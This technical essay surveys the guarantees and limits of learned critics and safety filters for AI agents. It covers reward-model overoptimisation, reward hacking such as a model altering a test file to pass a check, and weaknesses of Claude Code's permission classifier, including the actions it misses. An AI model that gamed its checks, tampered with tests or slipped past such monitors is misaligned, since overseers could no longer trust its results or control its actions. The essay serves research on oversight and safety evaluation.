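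None of these theorems establishes that the critic learned the right preference. The proof of the stability bound does not depend on training, so the bound also holds for a network with random non-negative weights. Mukherjee, Hauptmann and colleagues point out that a method returning the same image for every measurement is also stable.

Hauptmann, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Convergent regularization in inverse problems and linear plug-and-play denoisers*, describe a more revealing case, the *null-space network*. It starts from a conventional reconstruction and lets a neural network change only the part in the null space, so the result fits the measurement as well as the original reconstruction did. This is a convergent regularization if the starting method is suitable and the network has some Lipschitz bound. But starting from (5, 5), the network could return (10, 0) or (−90, 100),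 since both also add up to 10. Hauptmann and colleagues also compare several hand-made regularizers on a simulated CT scan and conclude that convergence is weak evidence of image quality.

### Accuracy against stability

A critic that has learned the right preference is limited in a different way. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Troublesome Kernel* that a method that performs too well on two or more images can hallucinate or become unstable. "Kernel" here means the null space, and the results apply to every reconstruction method, hand-made or learned.

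The conflict is easy to see if the two-pixel instrument is slightly more sensitive to the first pixel and records 1.01x₁ + x₂. It then reads 10.1 for the image (10, 0) and 10 for (0, 10). Suppose a method reconstructs each image to within 1 unit. The images are 14.1 units apart, so the outputs must be at least 12.1 apart. The readings differ by only 0.1, so the output has to change at least 121 times as fast as the measurement. In general, if two images are a distance D apart, their measurements are m apart, and the method's error on each is at most η, then its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

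L ≥ (D − 2η)/m.

Now suppose the designer limits L to 10 to keep the method stable. The two outputs can then be at most 1 unit apart, so the error on at least one image is 6.5 or more. A method that always answers (5, 5) is perfectly stable but wrong by about 7.1 on both images.

Gottschling and colleagues add that choosing the best compromise is generally difficult, and that hallucinations and instabilities, where they occur, are not rare events. Standard training may even encourage them. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) gives a more optimistic result for noisy data. It reports that highly accurate solutions appear impossible to compute stably with deep learning, but shows that when noise is high, networks can be very robust relative to that noise.

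Experimental results are also more encouraging than the theory might suggest. Earlier researchers had found tiny changes to measurements that caused severe artefacts in networks' reconstructions, but they had attacked only the networks. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, also attacked total variation (TV). For each image and noise level, they searched for the change to the measurement that caused the largest error. They trained more than 25 networks on several problems, including knee MRI, and in every scenario, some were at least as robust as TV.

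At the highest noise levels, one network's reconstructions contained false ellipses. Total variation (TV) reconstruction produced the same ellipses from the same altered measurements, so the attack, not the network, had introduced them. Training mattered more, since a network trained on noise-free measurements of handwritten digits failed badly once worst-case noise reached about 15%, and adding random noise during training prevented this.

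These results do not contradict the theorem. The inequality requires a large L only when two realistic images give nearly the same measurement, and a network can be accurate and stable on a collection of images with few such pairs. The search can reveal fragility, but it may have missed the worst possible change, so it does not prove robustness. Genzel and colleagues say they do not claim that every network is stable.

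These tests offer limited reassurance about critics of AI behaviour, because the networks tested produced reconstructions directly and were not critics. Mukherjee, Hauptmann and colleagues say that methods with a learned regularizer still need their own robustness study. Genzel and colleagues also argue that classifiers are more vulnerable than reconstruction networks, because a classifier's output changes suddenly at a boundary. A critic that blocks or permits actions has such a boundary.

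### A margin around a verdict

When a critic filters an agent's actions, there is always a score, and no measurement noise that anyone can turn down, so the theorems about existence and convergence have little to offer. A Lipschitz bound is more useful. If L is the bound and s(x) is the score of input x, then

|s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖.

Suppose L is 1, the critic blocks any action that scores above 0.5, and an action scores 0.1. The score is 0.4 below the threshold, so no change to the input smaller than 0.4 can flip the verdict. This guarantee is called a *certificate*, and it covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents within that limit.

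The certified distance is the margin divided by L, so a loose bound makes it tiny. A simple way to bound a network is to multiply the maximum factors by which its layers can stretch a distance. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the bound is 1,024 and the certified distance shrinks to 0.0004. The network's actual maximum stretch may be far lower, but proving that takes more computation. Designers can instead limit how much each layer stretches distances from the start, though this makes the network somewhat less expressive.

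A certificate of this kind is easy to interpret when the input is a robot's position in metres. It is harder to interpret for text, because a language model converts words into lists of numbers, and distance between those lists is a poor guide to meaning. "You may delete the backup" and "You may not delete the backup" differ by one word. Suppose they are 0.1 apart and a good critic scores deletion at 0.1 after the first sentence and 0.9 after the second. Its score has to change by 0.8 over a distance of 0.1, so L is at least 8. With a margin of 0.4, the certified distance is then at most 0.05, which is too short to cover a change as large as adding "not".

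This is the same conflict as in imaging. If the critic had a bound of 1, it would have to give both sentences nearly the same score, and the certificate would guarantee the wrong verdict on one of them. To solve this, the representation would have to place the two sentences further apart while keeping sentences with the same meaning close together. Building one that does both reliably is most of the work of building a good critic.

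A developer can avoid distances by listing word substitutions that should not matter and checking the critic on each one. A 20-word request with five synonyms for each word has only 100 single substitutions. If any combination is allowed, there are 6²⁰ versions of the request, or about 3.7 quadrillion, which is too many to check individually. The developer also has to be right that the synonyms preserve the meaning.

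### Staying inside a safe set

Control engineers can guarantee safety over time, and not just for one verdict, if they know how a system moves. They use a *control barrier function* h, which is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative outside. A filter then allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is how fast h is changing and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the condition slows its fall. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after a time t, so it never becomes negative.

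Take the car that is heading for a tree at speed v and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. Its distance from the tree, d, would be a bad choice for h, because a car 5 metres away at 20 metres per second has a positive d and no way to stop. Subtracting the stopping distance gives a better one:

h = d − v²/16.

If the car brakes at a rate b, then dh/dt = −v(1 − b/8). With α = 1 and v = 20, the car needs no braking at 45 metres, where h is 20. At 30 metres h is 5, and the filter requires braking of at least 6. At 25 metres h is 0, and the filter requires the full 8. The driver can be a person or a neural network that nobody understands, because the filter intervenes only when the proposed braking is too weak.

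The derivation is a few lines long, and anyone can check it. Like a learned constraint, though, its guarantee depends on how well the brakes work. If a wet road halves the braking, a crash is already inevitable at 30 metres, where h is still positive. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors are accurate, the filter acts quickly, and someone has correctly decided which states are unsafe.

### Learning the barrier

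For a robot with many joints, a person may not be able to find a suitable formula for h. A neural network can learn h from states labelled safe or unsafe, and training adds a penalty wherever the barrier condition fails. Good results on sampled states do not prove that the condition holds between them. A verifier has to prove that h is negative in every unsafe state and that, in every state where h is zero or more, some available action satisfies the condition.

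One method divides the possible states into cells and calculates limits on h and its slope that hold throughout each cell. If the limits are too loose to show whether the barrier conditions hold in a cell, the verifier divides that cell again. With 20 divisions per variable, a system with three variables has 8,000 cells, one with six has 64 million and one with twelve has about four thousand trillion. Dividing only the difficult cells greatly reduces the work, as does software that analyses the network's structure directly. Even so, most of the neural barriers that researchers had fully verified by 2025 were for simulated systems with fewer than ten variables. A verified neural barrier is as good as a hand-derived one, but both depend on an accurate model of the system and can fail when, for example, a wet road changes how a car moves.

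Software agents act in separate steps, so the equivalent condition is that h after an action must be at least (1 − γ) times h before it, with γ between 0 and 1. If h is the money left in a budget and γ is 0.5, each purchase can spend at most half of what remains. A program can predict the effect of a purchase exactly, and often also the effect of using disk space or granting a permission, but it cannot predict how a customer will react to an email. Without a model of what happens after the email is sent, nobody can check whether a critic's score for it meets the condition, even though the score may look like a barrier function. In practice, barrier guarantees for agents mostly apply to quantities that a hand-written constraint can already track.

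### Guarantees on average

If nobody can model the system, statistics can still give a guarantee about the critic's average error. *Conformal risk control* is a way of choosing the threshold. The developer sets aside n violations that played no part in training, runs the critic on them, and finds the highest threshold for which

(number missed + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Here α is the miss rate the developer will accept. With 199 violations and α = 5%, the threshold may miss at most 9 of them, because (9 + 1)/200 is 5%.

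If the next violation comes from the same source as the 199, it is equally likely to hold any rank when all 200 are sorted by score. The critic misses it only if it ranks among the lowest ten, which has a probability of at most 10/200. The method also works for other losses, such as the cost of the damage, as long as the loss has a known maximum and never rises when the critic becomes stricter.

The guarantee of catching 95% of violations doesn't depend on how good the critic is. Even a critic that scores at random can meet it, but only by flagging about 95% of everything. The false alarm rate at the chosen threshold therefore shows whether the critic is useful. The 5% miss rate is an average over all violations, so a critic can meet the guarantee and still miss every violation of a rare kind.

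The calculation no longer holds when new cases stop resembling the calibration sample. For example, a new software tool or a new version of the agent can produce violations that nearly always score low, so the next violation is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the developer knows how much more common each kind of case has become, weighting the calibration cases accordingly can restore the guarantee, but not for kinds of violation missing from the sample.

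An attacker does more damage because they can choose the case. An attacker who finds one violation that the critic misses can repeat it, which makes the miss rate on their requests 100%. Even one who tries 20 independent violations at random has a 64% chance of getting at least one through if the miss rate is 5%. Recalibrating on known attacks gives a fair estimate of the miss rate for those attacks, but only until attackers change their methods in response to the new threshold.

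| Guarantee | What it assumes | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A best answer exists | A Lipschitz bound, plus coercivity or a measurement that responds to every change | A score that keeps falling along the null space |
| The solver can reach a global minimum | A convex critic and data term | A critic with several valleys |
| The answer is unique and moves by at most βδ/(λρ) | A strongly convex critic and a linear forward operator | A very small λ, which makes the bound useless |
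| The answer converges as noise vanishes | Strong convexity, and a λ that shrinks more slowly than the noise | Noise that nobody can reduce; a wrong preference also survives in the limit |
| A small change cannot flip the verdict | A proven Lipschitz bound and a distance that reflects meaning | One word that reverses the meaning |
| The system stays in the safe set | A correct model of how it moves, a checked h and an action that always satisfies the condition | Weaker brakes, faulty sensors or effects nobody modelled |
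| The average miss rate is at most α | New violations that resemble the calibration sample | New tools, new kinds of violation or an opponent who chooses the cases |

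## Training a model against the critic or only filtering with it

Training a model against a critic changes the cases the critic judges, so a miss rate measured beforehand may no longer be accurate. A developer can freeze the critic and reward the model for high scores, retrain the critic as the model changes, add a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, or keep the critic out of training and use it only as a filter.

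### How optimisation finds a critic's errors

A critic's score is the true value of a response plus an error, so choosing high scores also selects for positive errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the mildest case, in which the error is independent of the true value and both are normally distributed. If the true values have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, a response that scores 10 points above average is on average only 8 points better, but responses with higher scores are still better on average.

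Errors that grow outside the training data do more damage. Gao and colleagues give the example of a critic whose training examples all favour longer answers. Suppose those answers had 50 to 300 words, and extra length stops helping at 400. The critic is right about ordinary answers, but a model rewarded for its score may write 2,000 words. A test on ordinary answers would not reveal the fault, because none is that long. Image regularizers have the same weakness, since Lunz and colleagues prove an improvement only for one small step.

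### The law of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this effect with *reward models*, which are learned critics that predict which of two responses people would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels.

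They then optimised against the smaller models. In *best-of-n selection*, a language model writes n responses and the critic picks the one with the highest score. The resulting KL divergence from the starting model is the average, over the selected responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The true reward, measured from the starting model's average, follows

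R(d) = d(α − βd).

The constant α is the initial rate at which true reward rises, and β determines how strongly the critic's errors reduce it. The slope of R is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β), with a value of α²/(4β). At twice that distance, R is back to zero.

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
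| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 responses is hardly better than choosing from 4, although the critic scores the chosen response much higher. Choosing from 16 already gives 90% of the possible gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger critics had a smaller β. For reinforcement learning, the best formula was d(α − β ln d). Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL divergence to make the same progress, so knowing a safe distance for one method is little help in choosing one for the other. The researchers warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a critic deliberately, and that the formulas may fail for models that can.

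Training without a separate critic does not avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

### Newer reward models and what they memorise

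Gao and colleagues found no clear scaling law for the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained critics with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each critic, they increased n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true reward.

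This peak grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. With noise-free labels, that curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained about half. For the smallest critic, ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the peak rises very slowly as comparisons are added.

The theory behind the curve assumes that a comparison provides no information about responses outside it. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the most a critic can do is identify the best of those 2M. If quality follows a normal distribution and every response is relevant to every prompt, the best one is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. This ceiling is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. A real critic can generalise from one response to another, but the experiments still produced a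 curve of the same shape.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow with ln M, so doubling the data (M) justifies an increase of only about 0.7. They tested selection and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but did not train a language model against the critics.

More data also gives a critic more irrelevant details to learn. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping samples of a dataset, so that each pair of responses appeared in 20 samples and was missing from 5. They measured memorisation by how much better the model ranked a pair when that pair was in its training data. They did this for two datasets of about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs.

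The reward models mostly memorised easy pairs, where people strongly preferred one response, rather than difficult pairs, where memorising might have helped. In one dataset, they also memorised which of 21 language models had written a response. In the other, they memorised pairs from people who had joined in a second wave of recruitment. On new pairs, they relied too heavily on length and on whether the response complied with the request, and they had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a refusal.

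That last tendency is worrying in a critic meant to restrain a model, because training against the critic would encourage long, compliant answers. Most of the evidence comes from a reward model with one billion parameters, though a smaller experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The results are also correlational, so they do not establish what causes a reward model's scores.

### DeepSeek's rules and the return of learned judges

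The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided learned critics where a rule was enough. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning with two rule-based rewards of equal weight. One was for a correct answer, which a program checked, and the other was for putting the reasoning between the required tags. During 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

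DeepSeek didn't use neural reward models on these tasks because it had observed that they are susceptible to *reward hacking* (specification gaming) during large-scale reinforcement learning. It also said that retraining them would have required a lot of computing power and complicated the process. Neither reason implies that rules judge individual answers more accurately. In the verifier study by Huang and colleagues, a fine-tuned checker was better than the rule on fixed data but later rewarded gibberish.

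For the full R1 model, DeepSeek brought learned critics back to judge general requests, which have no answer to check. It trained one critic for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, with preferred and rejected responses of comparable length so that the critic would not simply reward length. It trained another for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The final stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400. It found that more steps with these rewards might lead to reward hacking, so it tried to stop before the peak described by Gao and colleagues' law.

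More recent systems rely on learned judges for their main task. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model that searches for sources and writes long research answers. A language model scores each answer against a *rubric*, a list of explicit criteria, which leaves less room for the judge's own biases. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model researches the topic before writing the criteria, because ready-made rubrics often miss the specialist points that matter most. The method needs only 1,000 to 3,000 training examples. The model in training can also write its own rubrics, and when it did, overall performance was best in the third round.

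A rubric makes the standard easier for people to inspect, but a learned judge still decides whether an answer meets each criterion. A model trained against that judge can therefore learn to write answers that only appear to meet the criteria. If the judge also writes the rubric, anything it fails to look for will be missing from the criteria too.

### The argument over generated faces

Image generators have led people to argue for years about how far to trust learned critics. A *generative adversarial network* trains a generator to produce images, such as faces, while a discriminator learns to tell those images from real photographs. Nobody could write a complete rule for what makes an image a face, but these systems learned the concept from examples without leaving out anything important. Optimists conclude that machines can learn complicated human concepts, perhaps including human values,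 far more easily than people once expected.

Sceptics reply that producing a typical face is much easier than finding the image with the highest possible discriminator score. They predict that searching for that image, or continuing to train the generator after the discriminator stops learning, would produce something bizarre and inhuman. They also point out that a capable model could understand exactly what people want and still pursue the score, because training rewards the score.

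Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different images. The realistic faces are evidence that a discriminator can guide a generator while both are learning. The sceptics are concerned with images far from the discriminator's training data, and Gao and colleagues' results for language models support them there. Some optimists accept this but doubt that a critic needs to withstand unlimited optimisation, since a developer can stop earlier. The success of face generators therefore supports retraining a critic or optimising against it only lightly, but it is little evidence for freezing the critic and training for as long as the score rises.

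### Retraining the critic alongside the model

Retraining gives the critic examples of the model's latest behaviour, including any new ways of fooling it. Gao and colleagues estimate that in reinforcement learning, if a model covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new critic for each, the final true reward rises by βd ln k. With β = 0.2 and d = 5, four rounds would add 0.2 × 5 × 1.39 ≈ 1.4. This assumes α and β stay the same across rounds.

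Some researchers have extended adversarial imitation to language models, continuously training the critic on expert answers and the model's own. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and answers a question, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's, then judges which is the expert's or declares a tie.

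Allowing the critic to declare a tie helps because its task becomes harder as the policy improves. A critic that must choose between two equally good answers can only guess, which makes the policy's reward random. In one setting, the critic received a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for a mistake, so choosing an answer was better than declaring a tie only when the critic had more than a 55% chance of being right.

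The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same expert answers and with reinforcement learning from a true verifier. In Countdown, the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning on expert answers | Critic trained with the model | True verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
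| DeepMath, 1.5 billion parameters | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The critic nearly matched the verifier on Countdown, where checking an answer is easy, but scored about 9 points lower on DeepMath, where checking can be as hard as solving the problem. In poetry writing, which has no verifier, GPT-5 chose the larger model's poems over the experts' 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after fine-tuning.

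The critic must be retrained on past answers as well as the latest ones. Cai and colleagues keep all past answers in a *replay buffer* and include some in each update so that the critic retains what it learned earlier. Without the buffer, the smaller model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning. Disallowing ties instead reduced it to 38.6%.

A critic trained this way could still learn to recognise who wrote the reasoning instead of how good it is. To address this, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the model's own reasoning among the good examples when it reaches the expert's answer, and includes expert reasoning with inserted errors among the bad ones. The critic then can't separate good examples from bad by writing style alone.

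### A discriminator combined with a flawed rule

If a rule already checks part of the task, the critic can cover what the rule misses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two rewards:

reward = (1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) × D,

where D is the discriminator's probability that a human or other demonstrator produced the output. In repairing faulty code, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human ones. Training with the tests alone led the model to rewrite whole programs.

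The most relevant experiment used a deliberately flawed check. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return its solution with an unchanged test file, but it could pass by altering the file. After training with the check alone, the model altered the file in over 96% of cases. With the discriminator, the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating appeared briefly around step 30, then fell, probably because the discriminator learned to associate it with the model.

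The formula for an ideal discriminator, D = p_expert/(p_expert + p_model), supports this explanation. About 10% of the demonstrations also cheated. If the model cheats 96% of the time, D is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96) ≈ 0.09 for cheating and 0.90/(0.90 + 0.04) ≈ 0.96 for an honest solution. But if the model cheats only 1% of the time, D for cheating rises to 0.91, so an ideal discriminator would encourage cheating until it was as common as in the demonstrations. The observed 1% is better than the formula predicts, and developers should not count on it. A rule that rejected any change to the test file would also have prevented this hack, with almost no downside. The discriminator is more useful for hacks nobody has anticipated.

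Multiplying the rewards matters because, if they were added, a cheating solution would still earn 1 for passing the check, however low D was. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator complete stories in a writing task, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. Using summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier. The researchers say they reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

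Retraining can correct a critic only where the labels or demonstrations it learns from are right. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a related dilemma for a hypothetical future AI whose motivations keep adjusting to a reward. If the adjustment continues, the AI learns to exploit errors in the reward, for example by forcing people to give positive feedback. If it stops early, the AI must apply half-formed concepts to new situations, and the outcome depends on what it happened to learn first. The essay offers no general solution. Developers who retrain a critic therefore have reason to check whether the labels are right, as well as whether the critic agrees with them.

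### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

Another approach is to keep the model near behaviour that the critic can judge, usually with a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

The KL penalty does little if the starting model already misbehaves sometimes. A model that cheats in 10% of its responses can move to cheating every time at a KL divergence of −ln 0.10 ≈ 2.3. At 0.01, the strongest penalty weight Damani and colleagues tried, this would subtract about 0.02 from the reward, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. This may help explain why cheating stayed above 96% under every KL penalty they tested.

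Small changes in an agent's actions can also add up. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe a simulated insulin controller whose reward partly depends on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step changes the actions only a little, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise changes in *occupancy*, meaning how often an agent is in each situation and takes each action there.

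Nobody can calculate occupancy directly in a complex environment, so a discriminator estimates it. The discriminator learns to tell the new policy's situations and actions from those of a trusted base policy, and its output gives the ratio of how often they occur under each policy. The agent loses reward in proportion to that ratio, which measures how unfamiliar its behaviour is rather than how good it is.

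Laidlaw and colleagues measure the total change with the χ² divergence. This is the ratio of the new policy's frequency of each behaviour to the base policy's, averaged under the new policy, with 1 subtracted from the result. It penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more than KL divergence does. If an agent spends 10% of its time on something the base policy does 0.1% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.37 and χ² is 9.8. If the base policy did it only 0.001% of the time, KL would rise to 0.83 and χ² to about 1,000.

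They also prove a guarantee for *proxy* rewards, the imperfect rewards used in training. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. If the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r,

with both gains in standard deviations. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 2 and χ² is 4, the true gain is at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1. If χ² is 16, the bound falls to −0.5 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

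The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in three simulations. The proxies were hand-written rewards, so the method can also help when a rule is flawed. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and an agent trained on it alone blocked the on-ramps so that cars on the motorway could move faster.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
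| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The occupancy penalty prevented the collapse in every case. It recovered most of the possible gain in traffic and glucose control but little in the pandemic simulation, possibly because much better policies there would have to behave very differently from the base policy. These are best-case results, because the researchers report the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, and a developer usually cannot measure true reward so freely.

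For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the occupancy and action penalties are the same. They differ for agents that use tools or act over many turns, so the occupancy penalty is most promising there. It still needs a base policy whose behaviour people trust.

### Filtering without training

Filtering with a critic selects for the critic's errors much less strongly than training against it does. If the critic blocks 5% of a model's actions and the model tries again independently until one passes, the KL divergence from the unfiltered model is only −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. But an agent that reads each refusal and rewrites its action is searching for actions the critic wrongly allows, so developers should limit retries.

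Even fairly strong selection can be useful when the critic is good. Cai and colleagues used their finished critic to run a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each problem. This raised the smaller model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 53.6% without further training.

Only filtering with a critic doesn't teach the model to behave better. Suppose a model attempts 100 violations in every 10,000 actions, and a filter with 95% recall lets 5 through. If training against the critic reduces the attempts to 10 of the same kinds, the filter lets through only 0.5 on average. But if training leaves 10 violations that the critic always misses, all 10 get through and the log shows no flags. The critic gives both trained models a perfect score on the violations that get through, so the developer can't use that score to tell which model training has produced.

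A separate critic that isn't used in training can help distinguish real improvement from exploitation of the training critic. Damani and colleagues trained their story-writing model against one language-model judge and evaluated it with another, stronger one. For an agent, people should also label samples throughout training, since two judges can share the same errors. If the training critic's score keeps rising while human ratings fall, the model is past its best performance and the developer should return to an earlier version.

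A critic remains only a filter if developers also keep the sessions it passes out of the training data. If they fine-tune the model on those sessions, the violations the critic missed become examples to imitate. Repeating this over several versions trains the model against the critic, even though nobody used the critic's score as a reward.

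## Dividing the work between fixed rules and a critic

A developer can use fixed rules for some parts of an agent's behaviour and a critic for other parts. Image reconstruction has a precise version of this division, in which the measurements fix part of the image and a network may change only the rest.

### A network that cannot alter the measurements

Haltmeier and Hwang (2026), in *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems*, write this design, the null-space network, as

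f(x) = x + P·U(x).

Here x is a conventional reconstruction, U is a trained network that proposes a correction, and P removes the part of the proposal that would change the measurements. In the two-pixel example, suppose x is (5, 5) and U proposes adding (3, −1). That would raise the sum to 12, so P replaces the proposal with (2, −2). The result is (7, 3), which still adds up to 10.

Haltmeier and Hwang tested the restriction on small synthetic images, each containing one square. The simulated instrument recorded only some columns of each image. They trained two networks on 100 images of striped squares, then tested them on new striped squares and on plain grey ones. Both networks started from the same hand-made reconstruction.

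| Method | Striped squares, as in training (dB) | Plain squares (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made reconstruction alone | 15.5 | 23.7 |
| With an unrestricted network | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| With a network restricted to the null space | 15.9 | 27.3 |

On the plain squares, the unrestricted network made the reconstruction worse than using no network, while the restricted one cut the squared error by more than half. But on the striped squares, the restriction prevented most of the improvement a network could make. A restricted network cannot correct errors in the columns the instrument recorded, and those columns were noisy. Haltmeier and Hwang accept that the strict version may be too rigid when there is noise or the forward operator is wrong, and describe variants that allow small changes to the measured part. The test used only 20 images of each kind, so the direction of these results matters more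 than their size.

For an agent, a fixed rule can replace the critic's judgment wherever a program can check the condition. The rules forbid an action, allow it or leave it open, and the critic judges only the open cases. For example, a rule might forbid payments above $500, while the critic judges whether a smaller payment is what the user wanted.

This division of work succeeds only if the rules are right. A measurement limits the possible images because of physics, but a permission rule limits an agent because somebody decided it should. A rule that wrongly forbids something raises false alarms, and users complain, whereas a rule that wrongly allows something lets violations past the critic without alerting anyone.

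### What Claude Code keeps from its classifier

Claude Code has a rule of this kind that allows actions. Its auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier, but the agent can edit files inside the project folder without a classifier check. Anthropic reasons that people can review these edits through version control, and that the classifier should not delay routine coding.

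Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "stale" jobs when other people's jobs had similar names. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions. Of these, 51 (36%) were edits to project-folder files that recorded the state of jobs or stored data, and even a perfect classifier would have missed them because such edits are exempt from its checks. The real classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check and blocked 32% of the safe ones. In total, auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with Anthropic's, because they designed their requests to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The exemption is a problem beyond this test, since version control can restore a file but cannot undo what another system has already done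 in response to the edit.

Anthropic's own tests used more ordinary cases. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few real cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure is about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not mentioned overwriting the project's history. No simple rule can determine what such a phrase covers, so the critic should decide, even though it often gets this wrong.

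The alternative is usually a person clicking "approve". In August, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their normal permission requests. They blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The programmer and blogger Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the commands would still have run.

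Users' own rules had also become too broad to protect them. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, often one that let Python or another interpreter run anything. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

A rule also counts as fixed only if a program enforces it. Developers often write rules in a text file that the agent reads, but this only influences the agent, which can still break them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares such files with a gate that refuses forbidden requests. In one run it reports, the gate refused a destructive operation seven times, even though the agent had tried an administrator's token from a backup file. But agents crossed a boundary in only 4 of 60 runs with a neutral file and no gate, and the study's preset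 analysis was inconclusive, so the study does not establish how much a gate helps on average.

### Giving the critic the effects of a command

Sometimes neither a rule nor a critic has the information it needs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the command "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it removes a folder of build products in one project and the source code and its history in another. An approver that reads only the request and the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

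Their system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A program records which files the command changed, which passwords it read and what connections it attempted, then condenses the record into a few kilobytes. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. The work is divided much as it is in imaging, with a fixed procedure establishing what happened and the critic deciding only whether the user wanted it.

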